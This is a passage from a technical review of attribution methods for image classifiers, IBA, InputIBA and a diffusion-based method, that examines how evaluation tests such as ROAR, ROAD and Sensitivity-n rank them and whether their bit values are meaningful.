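where $R_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $S_c$ is the output for class $c$ before its conversion to a probability. If three sets have total scores of 10, 20 and 30, and removing them lowers the output by 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1.

Schulz and colleagues drew 100 sets for each value of $n$ and repeated this for 1,000 photographs. When they masked single pixels, all methods had correlations below about 0.1, too close together to separate them. Masking 8 × 8 tiles raised the correlations to about 0.3. IBA with $\beta = 10/k$ was then the best method on both networks once the masks covered more than about 2,000 pixels, or 4% of a 224 × 224 photograph. (Schulz and colleagues give this share as 2%.)

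Occlusion with 8 × 8 patches was bound to do perfectly when the masks were very small, because its score for a tile is the drop in output when that tile is removed. Ancona and colleagues argue that occlusion is better at explaining each feature in isolation, while Integrated Gradients is better at capturing the combined effect of several features. IBA's advantage likewise appears when many tiles are removed together, which fits a method that adds noise to the whole layer at once. Even there, a correlation of 0.3 means that the scores account for only about 9% of the variation in the output's drop.

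### Randomising the network's weights

A saliency map should change if the network changes. To test this, Schulz and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random values one layer at a time, starting with the last layer, until the whole network was random. After each step, they made new maps for 200 photographs and compared them with the originals. They measured similarity with SSIM, which compares the local patterns of two images and equals 1 when the images are identical.

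Randomizing only the final layer lowered the SSIM of IBA's maps by around 0.4, and lowered it more for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and LRP stayed similar even after a large part of the network was random, so they can't depend much on what the network has learned. The result for IBA's readout version means little, because its readout network had been trained on the original features.

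A method can fail this test, but passing it proves little, because a program that drew a new random map every time would also pass. IBA's result shows only that its maps depend on the trained weights.

### How fair the comparison was

IBA had an advantage in the degradation test because Schulz and colleagues chose its settings by their score on that test, from a search space of up to 3,024 combinations. The baselines mostly kept the settings suggested in their original papers, although Schulz and colleagues added a second LRP variant because it did better on the bounding-box test.

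A search of this size could explain IBA's lead of 0.008 over Guided Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. At $\beta = 100/k$, IBA does worse than Guided Grad-CAM in all four degradation columns. The search is less likely to explain IBA's lead on bounding boxes, because it didn't use the boxes and IBA beats every baseline on them even at $100/k$.

LeRF also resembles IBA's objective, which is to remove as much information as possible while the classifier still recognises the class. A good LeRF result therefore confirms that IBA works as intended, and that the regions it finds in one layer are still enough for the classifier to recognise the class when the test covers pixels instead of features.

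How a saliency map is prepared can matter more than the choice of method. On ResNet-50 with 8 × 8 tiles, the plain gradient scored 0.002, about the same as a random map, while its absolute value scored 0.287. Positive and negative values in the plain gradient probably cancel when the test sums them within a tile. The difference between these two scores is much larger than the gaps between the leading methods.

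The methods also use different layers of the network, which *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) criticises as a common source of unfair comparisons. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which in ResNet-50 has a 7 × 7 grid, so each location covers 32 × 32 pixels. IBA uses a layer with a 28 × 28 grid. Some of IBA's advantage over Grad-CAM may come from this finer grid, and a fair comparison of how they score regions would apply both at the same layer.

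### When the classifier has never seen such an image

Shu used the Insertion and Deletion tests, which add or remove individual pixels in order from the highest score to the lowest. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred image. A good map gives a large area under the probability curve for Insertion and a small one for Deletion. If Insertion and LeRF fill missing pixels the same way, they produce the same images in reverse order.

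All these tests give the classifier images unlike any it was trained on. When removing pixels from a photograph changes the output, the curves don't show whether the missing pixels mattered or the gaps themselves disrupted the network's processing.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, measured how much this matters by setting a network's weights by hand. The network counts the pixels of certain colours in an image of coloured patches and predicts the most common colour. Every pixel in a patch counts equally, so the correct map is known. In a second version, extra channels respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. They then ranked saliency methods by each test and compared this ranking with the ranking by agreement with the correct map:

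| Test | Rank correlation, predictable network | Rank correlation, network confused by unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion scores were almost useless for identifying which methods were right when unfamiliar colours disrupted the network's output. A colour counter is far simpler than ResNet-50, so these figures don't carry over to ImageNet. They are still a good reason not to rely on small differences in removal tests.

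Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to compare IBA with Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, which optimises a smooth mask on the input. They measured each map's precision (the share of its score that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how much of the correct map it recovers). All three methods recovered most of the pixels that supported the class, and IBA was the most accurate overall. The team blurred the correct map for this comparison, because none of the three methods produces fine detail, and ignored evidence against the class. The team isn't entirely independent, because Yang Zhang and Yawei Li also worked on InputIBA.

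### Retraining, and what a mask's shape gives away

Remove and Retrain (ROAR) removes the same share of top-scoring pixels from every training and test image, fills the gaps with a fixed value and retrains the network from scratch, so that it is tested on the kind of images it was trained on. If the retrained network is much less accurate, the map gave high scores to important pixels. Schulz and colleagues didn't run ROAR, which they describe as needing a lot of computation.

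The drawback is that the new classifier can learn from the gaps left by removed pixels. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this on CIFAR-10 in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*. They removed 70% of every image, including the central area with the object. In one version, they also removed a small region at the edge whose position depended on the class. The retrained classifier reached 88% accuracy with this clue and only about 60% without it, although both versions had lost most of the object.

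Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, show that ordinary saliency maps leave such clues too. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the image after the gaps have a new filling. The information that a retrained classifier can use is

$$I[x';C] = I[x';C\,|\,M] + I[M;C] - I[M;C\,|\,x']$$

The term $I[x';C|M]$ is the information the remaining pixels provide about the class when the mask is already known, which is what the test should measure. The term $I[M;C]$ is the information the mask's shape provides by itself. The last term is the information the mask could still add once the filled image is known, and it cancels the mask's contribution if the filling hides the mask well.

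Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, with both equally likely. A perfect map marks the object, and the test replaces it with grey. The remaining background contains no information about the class, so the first term is 0. But the position of the grey patch reveals the class, so $I[M;C]$ is 1 bit. The patch is visible in the filled image, so the last term is 0 and the total is 1 bit. The retrained classifier is right every time, and the perfect map gets the worst possible MoRF score. If the filling looked exactly like the background, nobody could locate the patch. The last term would then be 1 bit, giving the correct total of 0.

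This is the same mask leakage as in the jointly trained methods, but here it distorts the test instead of the explanation. To measure this leakage, Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for complete images. A small network could also tell filled pixels from original ones almost without error when the fill was a fixed value.

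### Filling the gaps less visibly

To fix this, they fill in the missing pixels in a way that is harder to detect. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.5. Where several missing pixels touch, their values depend on one another, so the method solves for them together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise exact averages.

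With a fixed filling, MoRF and LeRF gave unrelated rankings of eight saliency methods (rank correlation −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without). For example, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients ranked worst in its group under MoRF and best under LeRF. The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without.

It also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 under MoRF and 0.94 under LeRF, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for the fixed filling. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining and call their method Remove and Debias (ROAD). Evaluating one saliency method took 33 seconds with ROAD and about 65 minutes with ROAR.

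Schulz and colleagues' degradation test never retrains the classifier, so the classifier can't learn to predict the class from the pattern of removed tiles. That pattern could still leak some information. Once LeRF has covered everything around a monkey with a constant value, the remaining patch roughly follows the monkey's outline, and the classifier may respond to that shape. Square tiles make the outline crude, so the effect is probably smaller than in ROAR. But the constant filling remains a concern, because Rong and colleagues found that the two removal orders disagreed even without retraining. The comparison between IBA and Guided Grad-CAM is worth repeating with ROAD's filling, since a difference of 0.008 might disappear.

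### Later benchmarks mostly leave IBA out

Newer evaluations from outside the IBA group could settle how well IBA ranks, but three from 2024 don't include it. One is the study by Schwenke and Atzmueller. Another, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), compares only methods that propagate scores or gradients through the network. It excludes methods that perturb or mask features, on the grounds that they are unreliable and slow.

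The third study, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024), is still informative about the 2020 results. It compares eight methods on six convolutional networks and four sets of images, under MoRF and LeRF. Duan and colleagues call a rank correlation above 0.8 strong. The rankings agreed this strongly in 2 of 18 comparisons when only the network changed, in 5 of 18 when only the dataset changed, and in none of the nine comparisons between MoRF and LeRF. ROAD did no better in the four settings they tried, although it had made MoRF and LeRF agree in the study by Rong and colleagues.

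Guided Grad-CAM, the strongest baseline in the degradation test of 2020, came seventh of eight in their overall ranking. Integrated Gradients came second, although it had been far behind Guided Grad-CAM in 2020. Their rankings were stable across different stages of the same training run, so random variation during training is unlikely to explain these differences. IBA's narrow lead on two networks and one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere. Its lead in the bounding-box test was much larger, but these benchmarks don't test whether that lead holds on other data.

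### Good rankings don't validate the bits

Multiplying every IBA score by 100, so that the monkeys' faces got 300 bits per pixel instead of 3, would not change any of its 2020 results. The degradation and bounding-box tests use only the order of the scores. Sensitivity-n uses a correlation, which doesn't change when all scores are multiplied by the same factor. In the randomisation test, Schulz and colleagues rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before comparing it.

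Sensitivity-n doesn't test whether the zeros are correct either, though zero is the only score that comes with a guarantee. All the random sets for a given $n$ contain the same number of pixels, so adding 1 bit to every pixel's score raises each set's total by the same amount. This doesn't change the correlation, even though the map no longer contains any zeros.

In the published ResNet-50 results, raising $\beta$ from $1/k$ to $10/k$ reduces the average information that IBA reports by a factor of about 2.5 but changes the degradation scores by at most 0.002. The two sets of bit values can't both equal the amount of information the classifier needs, and we can't use the degradation scores to choose between them.

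Li and colleagues make a similar objection to tests that use only the order of scores. If one method scores three features 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 1, 1.1 and 100, Deletion removes the features in the same order and rates both methods equally. Li and colleagues propose two measures that take the size of the scores into account. Soundness is the share of the total score that falls on features the classifier can use. Completeness is how far accuracy falls when all features with scores above a threshold are removed, which should leave little usable evidence if the map is good.

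Soundness is a ratio, so it would be the same for 3 bits and 300 bits. Completeness depends on the threshold, but it measures a loss of accuracy, which doesn't convert into bits. Li and colleagues say that a model's performance can show which of two sets of features has more information, but that measuring the exact difference would need much stronger assumptions.

Checking the bit values directly would require a layer where the true information is known. In the earlier example of 512 identical channels, IBA gives 327 bits when the true figure is 4.5. If every location had the same overcount, the map would still rank the locations correctly and could pass every test in this comparison.

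## InputIBA: finding the mask on the pixels themselves

Moving IBA's noise closer to the pixels gives a finer grid, but it can make the relevant object disappear from the map. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this in VGG-16 with a photograph of a broom. IBA marks the broom at conv4_1, but the map from conv1_1 is nearly even and doesn't pick it out.

The InputIBA paper attributes the problem to the Gaussian $Q$, which overstates the information, especially in layers near the input. For example, suppose an 8 × 8 patch of wall has uniform brightness, which follows a Gaussian distribution across photographs. With half-open masks, IBA's information penalty for the 64 pixels averages about 41 bits. The true information is 3 bits, because the masked pixels are noisy copies of a single value. When the penalty is this inflated, the optimisation can reduce its loss by covering even the broom with noise.

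InputIBA first finds the relevant features in a deep layer, then searches for the pixels that produce them. This avoids having to choose between a blurred map and a very loose bound.

### Three optimisations for one map

The first stage runs ordinary IBA at conv4_1 with the usual ten steps and recommended $\beta$. It produces a mask $\lambda^*$ and the noisy features $Z^* = \lambda^*R + (1-\lambda^*)\epsilon$, from which the classifier can still recognise the broom.

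The second stage looks for a mask $\lambda_G$ on the photograph $I$ that leads to the same noisy features:

$$\min_{\lambda_G} D\big[P(f(Z_G)),\,P(Z^*)\big], \qquad Z_G = \lambda_G I + (1-\lambda_G)\,\epsilon_G$$

Here $f$ is the part of VGG-16 up to conv4_1. Both sets of features are random, so the method has to match their distributions. $D$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the values of one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

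Nobody can compute this distance directly for 401,408 activations, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it with a Wasserstein GAN. A small network, the discriminator, learns to give different scores to features from the masked photograph and to 200 samples of $Z^*$. The difference between the average scores is the estimate. The method adjusts $\lambda_G$ to reduce it, and also learns the mean and standard deviation of the pixel noise. It masks slightly altered copies of the original photograph because the explanation is meant to hold for very similar images too.

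The match can only be approximate, because each activation in $Z^*$ has its own independent noise, whereas noise added to a pixel reaches many activations at once.

Khakzar (2023), in *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation*, calls this detour through the deep layer the main contribution of the work. A search for a mask directly on the pixels can find a random-looking pattern that changes the output a lot without marking anything meaningful. Earlier methods avoided such patterns by requiring the mask to be smooth, but they lost fine detail as a result. Khakzar argues that deep features already encode which pixels belong together, so they can guide the search without a smoothness requirement. He had seen something similar in earlier experiments, where adversarial changes to an image fell on the relevant pixels if he allowed them to act only through the most important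 neurons.

The third stage also works on the pixels and fits the final mask, $\Lambda$. Over 60 iterations, it minimises the cross-entropy for the chosen class plus an information penalty, with $\beta$ set to 20. The penalty uses the mask from the second stage as a prior for which pixels should be open.

### What a pixel costs

With the final mask in place, a pixel has a mean of $\Lambda I + (1-\Lambda)\mu$ and a standard deviation of $(1-\Lambda)\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe the input noise. IBA would compare this distribution with pure noise. InputIBA compares it with the distribution of a pixel that has passed through both masks, with a combined mask value of $\lambda_G\Lambda$. If $z$ is the pixel's distance from $\mu$ in standard deviations, the KL divergence between the two is

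$$\ln\frac{1-\lambda_G\Lambda}{1-\Lambda} + \frac{(1-\Lambda)^2 + z^2\Lambda^2(1-\lambda_G)^2}{2(1-\lambda_G\Lambda)^2} - \frac{1}{2}\ \text{nats}$$

For an average pixel, $z = 0$. At $\Lambda = 0.5$ and $\lambda_G = 0$, the cost is 0.693 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0.32 nats, exactly as in IBA. With $\lambda_G = 0.5$ it falls to 0.405 + 0.222 − 0.5 = 0.13 nats, and with $\lambda_G = 1$ it is zero. The table gives more values, in nats:

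| Pixel and final mask | λ_G = 0 | λ_G = 0.5 | λ_G = 0.9 | λ_G = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pixel, Λ = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Average pixel, Λ = 0.9 | 1.81 | 1.22 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Pixel with z = 2, Λ = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.025 | 0 |

The second-stage mask therefore lowers the information penalty for opening pixels that it left open. If it left a pixel fully open, the final mask can open that pixel without any penalty, and only the cross-entropy can push the optimisation to close it. If it closed a pixel, reopening it incurs the same penalty as in IBA. A mistake in the second stage can easily persist through the third, particularly if the second stage left an irrelevant pixel open.

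The discount also changes what the number measures. Averaged over photographs, IBA's information term is an upper bound on the mutual information, because $Q$ is the same for every photograph. InputIBA's reference distribution contains the photograph itself, so the proof of the bound no longer applies. Suppose a pixel's brightness is Gaussian across photographs and $\Lambda$ is fixed at 0.5. The noisy pixel then carries 0.5 bits about the original, whatever the value of $\lambda_G$, but InputIBA's formula gives an average of 0.26 bits when $\lambda_G = 0.5$ and zero when $\lambda_G = 1$. The formula measures how far the final mask departs from a prior built on the same image, which is a reasonable penalty for an optimisation but not an amount of information about the photograph.

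Two further assumptions affect the information penalty. Zhang and colleagues still treat the pixels as independent, though they say that dropping this assumption would give a better approximation. The discount lowers the penalty for pixels that the second stage left open, but it doesn't model the shared brightness of the wall. The formula also gives the doubly masked pixel a standard deviation of $(1-\lambda_G\Lambda)\sigma$, which is correct only if both masks use the same random draw of noise. With separate draws from the same distribution, the penalty at $\Lambda = \lambda_G = 0.5$ would be 0.012 nats instead of 0.13.

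The other half of the objective is the information about the label, $I[Y;Z]$. Zhang and colleagues prove that minimising the cross-entropy also maximises this information near a single image, assuming that all neighbours of the image have the same label and the same distribution of noisy features. But under these assumptions the label has no entropy there and the noisy features carry no information about which neighbour they came from, so both mutual informations are zero for every mask. The theorem supports fitting the mask to a chosen label, but it doesn't establish how many bits the mask preserves.

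### A map without bits

The picture InputIBA produces is the mask $\Lambda$ itself, with values from 0 to 1. A value of 0.8 means that the noisy pixel is 80% original brightness and 20% noise, which makes it more specific than a score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. But mask values don't measure information, so adding them up over the broom doesn't give the broom's total in bits. They aren't proportional to information either, because the true information rises much faster than the mask value as the mask opens.

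InputIBA produces higher-resolution maps than IBA, but it no longer measures in bits, the unit that distinguished IBA from older saliency methods. Converting the mask back into bits is difficult because the information formula would assign almost none to the pixels that the second stage left open, so the broom could become the darkest part of the map. Setting $\lambda_G$ to zero would avoid this, but it would bring back the Gaussian approximation that fails near the input.

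### Finer maps and the heat ratio

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs. They introduced a metric, the Effective Heat Ratio, to measure how well a map locates the object. The older bounding-box test uses only the order of the scores, so a map can get a perfect result even if it gives every background pixel a quarter of the maximum score.

The new metric keeps the pixels that score above a threshold, adds up the scores of those inside the box, and divides by the number of all pixels kept. If 1,000 pixels remain and 600 of them lie in the box with an average score of 0.5, the ratio is 0.3. The final figure is the area under the curve of this ratio plotted against the threshold. The table lists it alongside the Insertion and Deletion results. Higher is better for the new metric and Insertion, and lower is better for Deletion.

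| Method | Heat ratio | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputIBA | 0.476 | 0.710 | 0.045 |
| IBA | 0.356 | 0.713 | 0.090 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.283 | 0.703 | 0.133 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.421 | 0.529 | 0.132 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 0.421 | 0.676 | 0.135 |
| DeepSHAP (approximate Shapley values) | 0.183 | 0.430 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.155 | 0.358 | 0.210 |

InputIBA has the best heat ratio, well ahead of IBA, whose enlarged maps spill over the edges of the object. Guided Backpropagation ties for second and also beats IBA, even though its maps, unlike IBA's, hardly change when much of the network has random weights. In Schulz and colleagues' bounding-box test, IBA was far ahead of Guided Backpropagation, so a change of metric was enough to reverse their ranking.

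Khakzar thinks Guided Backpropagation mostly shows prominent image features such as edges. The sharpest edges in a photograph are often on the main object, so a map of edges may fit the box well regardless of what the classifier uses. He says the heat ratio measures how fine-grained a map is, not whether it is reliable, and is useful only after a method has passed other objective tests.

Halving every score also halves the ratio, so the maps need a common scale to be comparable. If a map has a few extreme pixels, scaling its maximum to 1 leaves low scores almost everywhere else, which may explain part of the low figure for Integrated Gradients.

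InputIBA passes the weight-randomisation test. When Zhang and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 photographs, the similarity between the original maps and those from the randomised network quickly fell towards zero.

### What the removal tests add

The Insertion scores of InputIBA and IBA differ by 0.003, which is less than the standard error of either. The Deletion scores differ clearly, with an area of 0.045 for InputIBA and 0.090 for IBA. Fine-grained maps might have an advantage in the Deletion test because scattered black pixels can confuse a classifier, but this can't fully explain the result, since Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients are also fine-grained and did much worse. In the Sensitivity-n test, InputIBA's scores predicted the effect of random masks better than any other method's once the masks covered more than 100 pixels.

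The results were less favourable to InputIBA when Zhang and colleagues ran ROAR on CIFAR10. With DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. It dropped earlier with InputIBA and IBA, but Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations did slightly better than both.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that smooth maps had an advantage in ROAR. When they smoothed InputIBA's maps, its result became similar to those of the two leading methods. A retrained network can probably infer an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but removing pixels according to a smooth map removes the neighbours too. ROAR can therefore show that InputIBA finds the right area, but maps don't score higher for the fine detail that the two extra stages were meant to provide.

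Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, tested InputIBA on VGG-16 as a baseline for their own pixel-level method. They subtracted the Deletion area from the Insertion area and got 0.841 for InputIBA, 0.774 for IBA and 0.152 for Guided Backpropagation. The same subtraction on the 2021 figures gives 0.665, 0.623 and 0.397. The 2025 group filled deleted pixels with noise and the 2021 group used black, which may account for some of the change. InputIBA scored higher than IBA both times, but its lead over Guided Backpropagation was much larger in the 2025 test.

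In another test, Chen and colleagues started from an image of pure noise and restored colour values in order of their score until the classifier was 90% confident. InputIBA needed 13.2% of the values and IBA 16.5%. They then used hand-drawn outlines from a different dataset to check what share of the restored values lay on the object. IBA did slightly better, with 48.8% against InputIBA's 46.8%. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because each method restored a different number of values, but they aren't evidence that InputIBA's finer maps follow an object's outline more closely. Chen and colleagues also describe the maps' edges as somewhat blurry and note that some of the scores fall on the background.

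### Film reviews

Since the final mask is on the input, InputIBA doesn't need a network whose layers preserve positions. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, using a four-layer LSTM trained to classify them as positive or negative. An LSTM reads a text word by word and updates an internal state, so its state at one word also contains information about earlier words.

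This makes IBA's scores hard to assign to individual words. To apply IBA, Zhang and colleagues added noise to a hidden layer and gave each word the score of the state at its position. In their example of a glowing review, IBA gave high scores to all the words. For InputIBA, they ran the first stage after the last LSTM layer and fitted the input masks to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words. In the same review, InputIBA picked out words that Zhang and colleagues considered relevant. So did Integrated Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on partly masked copies of the text.

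In the Sensitivity-n test, InputIBA's scores had the highest correlation with the change in output when the masks covered less than half of the words. LIME also did well. InputIBA's Insertion and Deletion results were consistent with this. On text, InputIBA clearly improved on IBA but had less of an advantage over LIME, which needs no access to the network's layers.

### Time, settings and the method's own warnings

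InputIBA takes 24 seconds to produce one map of a 224 × 224 photograph on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. At that rate, the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take about two weeks. Most of the tests above used 1,000 or 2,000 images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the second stage makes the method slower than IBA and that the procedure is complicated, which may discourage people from using it.

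InputIBA also has more settings to choose. Besides the deep layer and its $\beta$, there is a second $\beta$ for the input mask, and the maps vary with the number of steps in the second and third stages. *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (2023) applied InputIBA to a model that classifies groups of cell images. It tried every convolutional layer of a ResNet, chose the third because it gave "the best signal", and set the input $\beta$ to 40, twice the value used for ImageNet. If people choose a layer because its maps look right, those maps are not independent evidence that the model uses the right parts of the image.

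Zhang and colleagues ask readers to use both IBA and InputIBA with caution. They point out that researchers draw conclusions from one saliency method without knowing whether another would support those conclusions, and that mistakes could do serious harm in medical imaging. Their results also suggest that a sound theoretical basis doesn't guarantee good performance. DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients both rest on axioms from game theory, yet they did poorly on images in the Sensitivity-n, Insertion and Deletion, and ROAR tests.

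## Diffusion noise: computing information from denoising error

InputIBA moved the mask to the pixels but stopped measuring information in bits, because IBA's Gaussian approximation fails near the input. In *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, published in the AAAI proceedings in April 2025, Chen and colleagues try to mask the pixels and still measure information in bits. They add noise directly to the pixels and use how well a neural network can remove it to work out how much information survives. Diffusion models, the image generators behind many text-to-image tools, contain a denoising network of this kind.

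### Information as accumulated denoising error

Take one pixel whose brightness $x$, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, reaches an observer as $z = \sqrt{\gamma}\,x + \epsilon$. The noise $\epsilon$ is a standard Gaussian, so $\gamma$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. The observer's best guess is the average of all brightness values that could have produced $z$, weighted by their probability. The mean squared error of that guess, $\text{mmse}(\gamma)$, is the smallest that any denoiser can achieve. Guo, Shamai and Verdú (2005), in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, proved that

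$$\frac{dI}{d\gamma} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mmse}(\gamma)\ \text{nats}$$

for any distribution of $x$ with finite variance.

Their proof raises the ratio in tiny steps. Going from $\gamma$ to $\gamma + \delta$ is equivalent to giving the observer a second, extremely noisy look at the pixel, with a ratio of only $\delta$. Such a look provides information equal to $\delta/2$ times the variance of whatever the observer doesn't yet know, regardless of the shape of the distribution. That remaining variance is the denoising error. Adding up the steps from a ratio of zero gives

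$$I(\gamma) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{\gamma} \text{mmse}(\gamma')\,d\gamma'$$

If the brightness is Gaussian, the best guess is $\sqrt{\gamma}\,z/(1+\gamma)$ and its error is $1/(1+\gamma)$. The integral is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+\gamma)$, which is the Gaussian channel formula. At $\gamma = 3$, the error has dropped from 1 to 0.25 and the information is 1 bit. A pixel that is equally likely to be +1 or −1, with no other values possible, is easier to denoise, so it provides only about 0.85 bits at the same ratio, and never more than 1 bit at any ratio.

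When many pixels have the same signal-to-noise ratio $\gamma$, the theorem uses the sum of their errors, so it accounts for the information they share. IBA's formula gave about 41 bits for a wall patch of 64 identical pixels with equal signal and noise. A good denoiser averages the 64 noisy copies, which lowers each pixel's error to $1/(1+64\gamma)$. The theorem's integral up to $\gamma = 1$ is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 65$, or about 3 bits, which is the true value.

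*Information-Theoretic Diffusion* (Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg, 2023) gives a version for single photographs. It replaces mutual information with the KL divergence for one image and averages the error over the noise only. The denoiser must still be the best one for the whole collection. For a Gaussian value two standard deviations from its mean, with equal signal and noise, this version gives the exact divergence of 1.58 bits, whereas IBA's formula gave 1.18. A trained denoiser is worse than the best possible one, so its average error is too high, and so is the average information computed from it.

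### One network sets the noise, the other measures it

Chen and colleagues use two networks for their map. Both resemble the U-Net, an architecture that takes an image and returns a grid of the same size. The first network outputs a value $\alpha$ for every colour value in the photograph, and the classifier then receives

$$z = \sqrt{\text{sigmoid}(\alpha)}\;x + \sqrt{\text{sigmoid}(-\alpha)}\;\epsilon$$

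Here $\alpha$ is the natural logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. At $\alpha = 0$, signal and noise are equally strong. At $\alpha = 1.1$, the ratio is 3. The squares of the two weights sum to 1, so if the pixel values have variance 1, the total variance stays the same. IBA's half-open mask, by contrast, halves the variance.

Training lowers the cross-entropy for the image's label plus $\beta$ times the average of $\alpha$. It uses gradients backpropagated through the frozen classifier, although Chen and colleagues list reliance on gradients as a weakness of earlier methods.

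The second network is the denoiser. It receives the noisy image and the noise levels and learns to predict $\epsilon$. Once both networks are trained, the score of colour value $i$ is

$$A_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{\alpha_i} \big(\epsilon_i - \hat\epsilon_i\big)^2\,d\alpha'_i$$

where $\hat\epsilon_i$ is the denoiser's prediction. The computation approximates the integral by measuring the error at a series of noise levels and adding up trapezoids.

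### The loss doesn't contain the information

Chen and colleagues argue that lowering the signal-to-noise ratio is equivalent to lowering the mutual information. More noise never increases the information, but the first network has to trade information against cross-entropy, so the size of each reduction also matters.

For a unit Gaussian pixel, lowering $\alpha$ from 10 to 5 removes 3.6 bits, while lowering it from −5 to −10 removes only 0.005 because almost no information was left. The loss rewards both changes equally. The reward also doesn't depend on how much information the pixels share. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0 to −1 across the 64 identical wall pixels removes 0.7 bits from the patch, and the same change across 64 independent Gaussian pixels would remove 17.5 bits for the same reward. The denoiser could correct IBA's overcount, but it is used only after the first network has selected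 which pixels to keep.

The printed loss also has no minimum. Cross-entropy stays finite even when the classifier sees pure noise, but the average of $\alpha$ can decrease without limit, so the loss for an entirely noisy image can too. Training can still produce a useful mask if the cross-entropy stops $\alpha$ from falling at important pixels while it keeps falling at the others. The final values of $\alpha$ at those other pixels would then depend on when training stops. A lower limit on $\alpha$ would fix this, but the published algorithm doesn't include one.

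### Splitting the total between pixels

The total information in an image with a different noise level at each pixel doesn't depend on the order in which the noise came off. Each pixel's share does. Take two pixels that are exact copies of each other, with a Gaussian brightness and a final ratio of 1 each. Together they provide $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 3 = 0.792$ bits, and the theorem allows several ways to divide them:

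| How the noise comes off | Pixel 1 (bits) | Pixel 2 (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 first, then pixel 2 | 0.500 | 0.292 | 0.792 |
| Pixel 2 first, then pixel 1 | 0.292 | 0.500 | 0.792 |
| Both at the same rate | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.792 |
| Each alone, with the other pure noise | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Each alone, with the other at its final level | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.585 |

Whichever pixel comes second adds less information, because the first has already revealed part of their shared brightness. In the last two rows, the shares don't add up to the right total. Chen and colleagues' formula varies the noise at pixel $i$ but doesn't specify the noise at the other pixels, so it could describe any of the last three rows. Integrated Gradients requires a similar choice of path, and Shapley values avoid choosing an order by averaging over all of them.

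Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, use a single noise level for all pixels at once, as in the third row. Their shares add up correctly, but they acknowledge that the split doesn't separate the information a pixel alone provides from the information it has in common with other pixels.

### What a denoiser learns from one photograph

The theorem requires a denoiser that models the general distribution of photographs. Chen and colleagues define theirs as an average over the data distribution, but their training algorithm takes "an image x" as input and draws only new noise at each step. If that means one photograph, the best denoiser memorises it, subtracts it from $z$ and recovers the noise exactly. The error is then zero at every noise level, so every pixel is assigned zero bits.

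Zero is the correct answer to that question, since a collection with only one photograph has no uncertainty to remove. Any positive score would come from imperfect memorisation, so longer training or a larger network would change the map. If the algorithm instead takes a new photograph at each step, the denoiser is an ordinary diffusion model and its error estimates information about photographs. The paper's main text doesn't specify which procedure is used.

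The noise levels used in training are a problem under either reading. The algorithm draws each $\alpha$ independently from a standard Gaussian, so about 95% of the ratios lie between 0.14 and 7.4. A 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 colour values, so the average $\alpha$ across the image is almost exactly 0. The first network's masks should look quite different, with a few clear values and heavy noise everywhere else. The denoiser therefore has to extrapolate, much as EVAL-X did when it evaluated single-pixel explanations.

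### Half a bit missing at the start

The theorem integrates from a ratio of 0, where the observer knows nothing, and so does the first formula that Chen and colleagues give for their map. The version they compute uses $\alpha$ instead of the ratio. Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg had made the same change of variable, which also replaces the error in the pixel with the error in the noise, so the new integrand is correct. But a ratio of 0 corresponds to $\alpha = -\infty$. An integral that starts at $\alpha = 0$ starts at a ratio of 1 and omits the information gained at lower ratios.

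For a unit Gaussian pixel with an ideal denoiser, the effect is easy to calculate:

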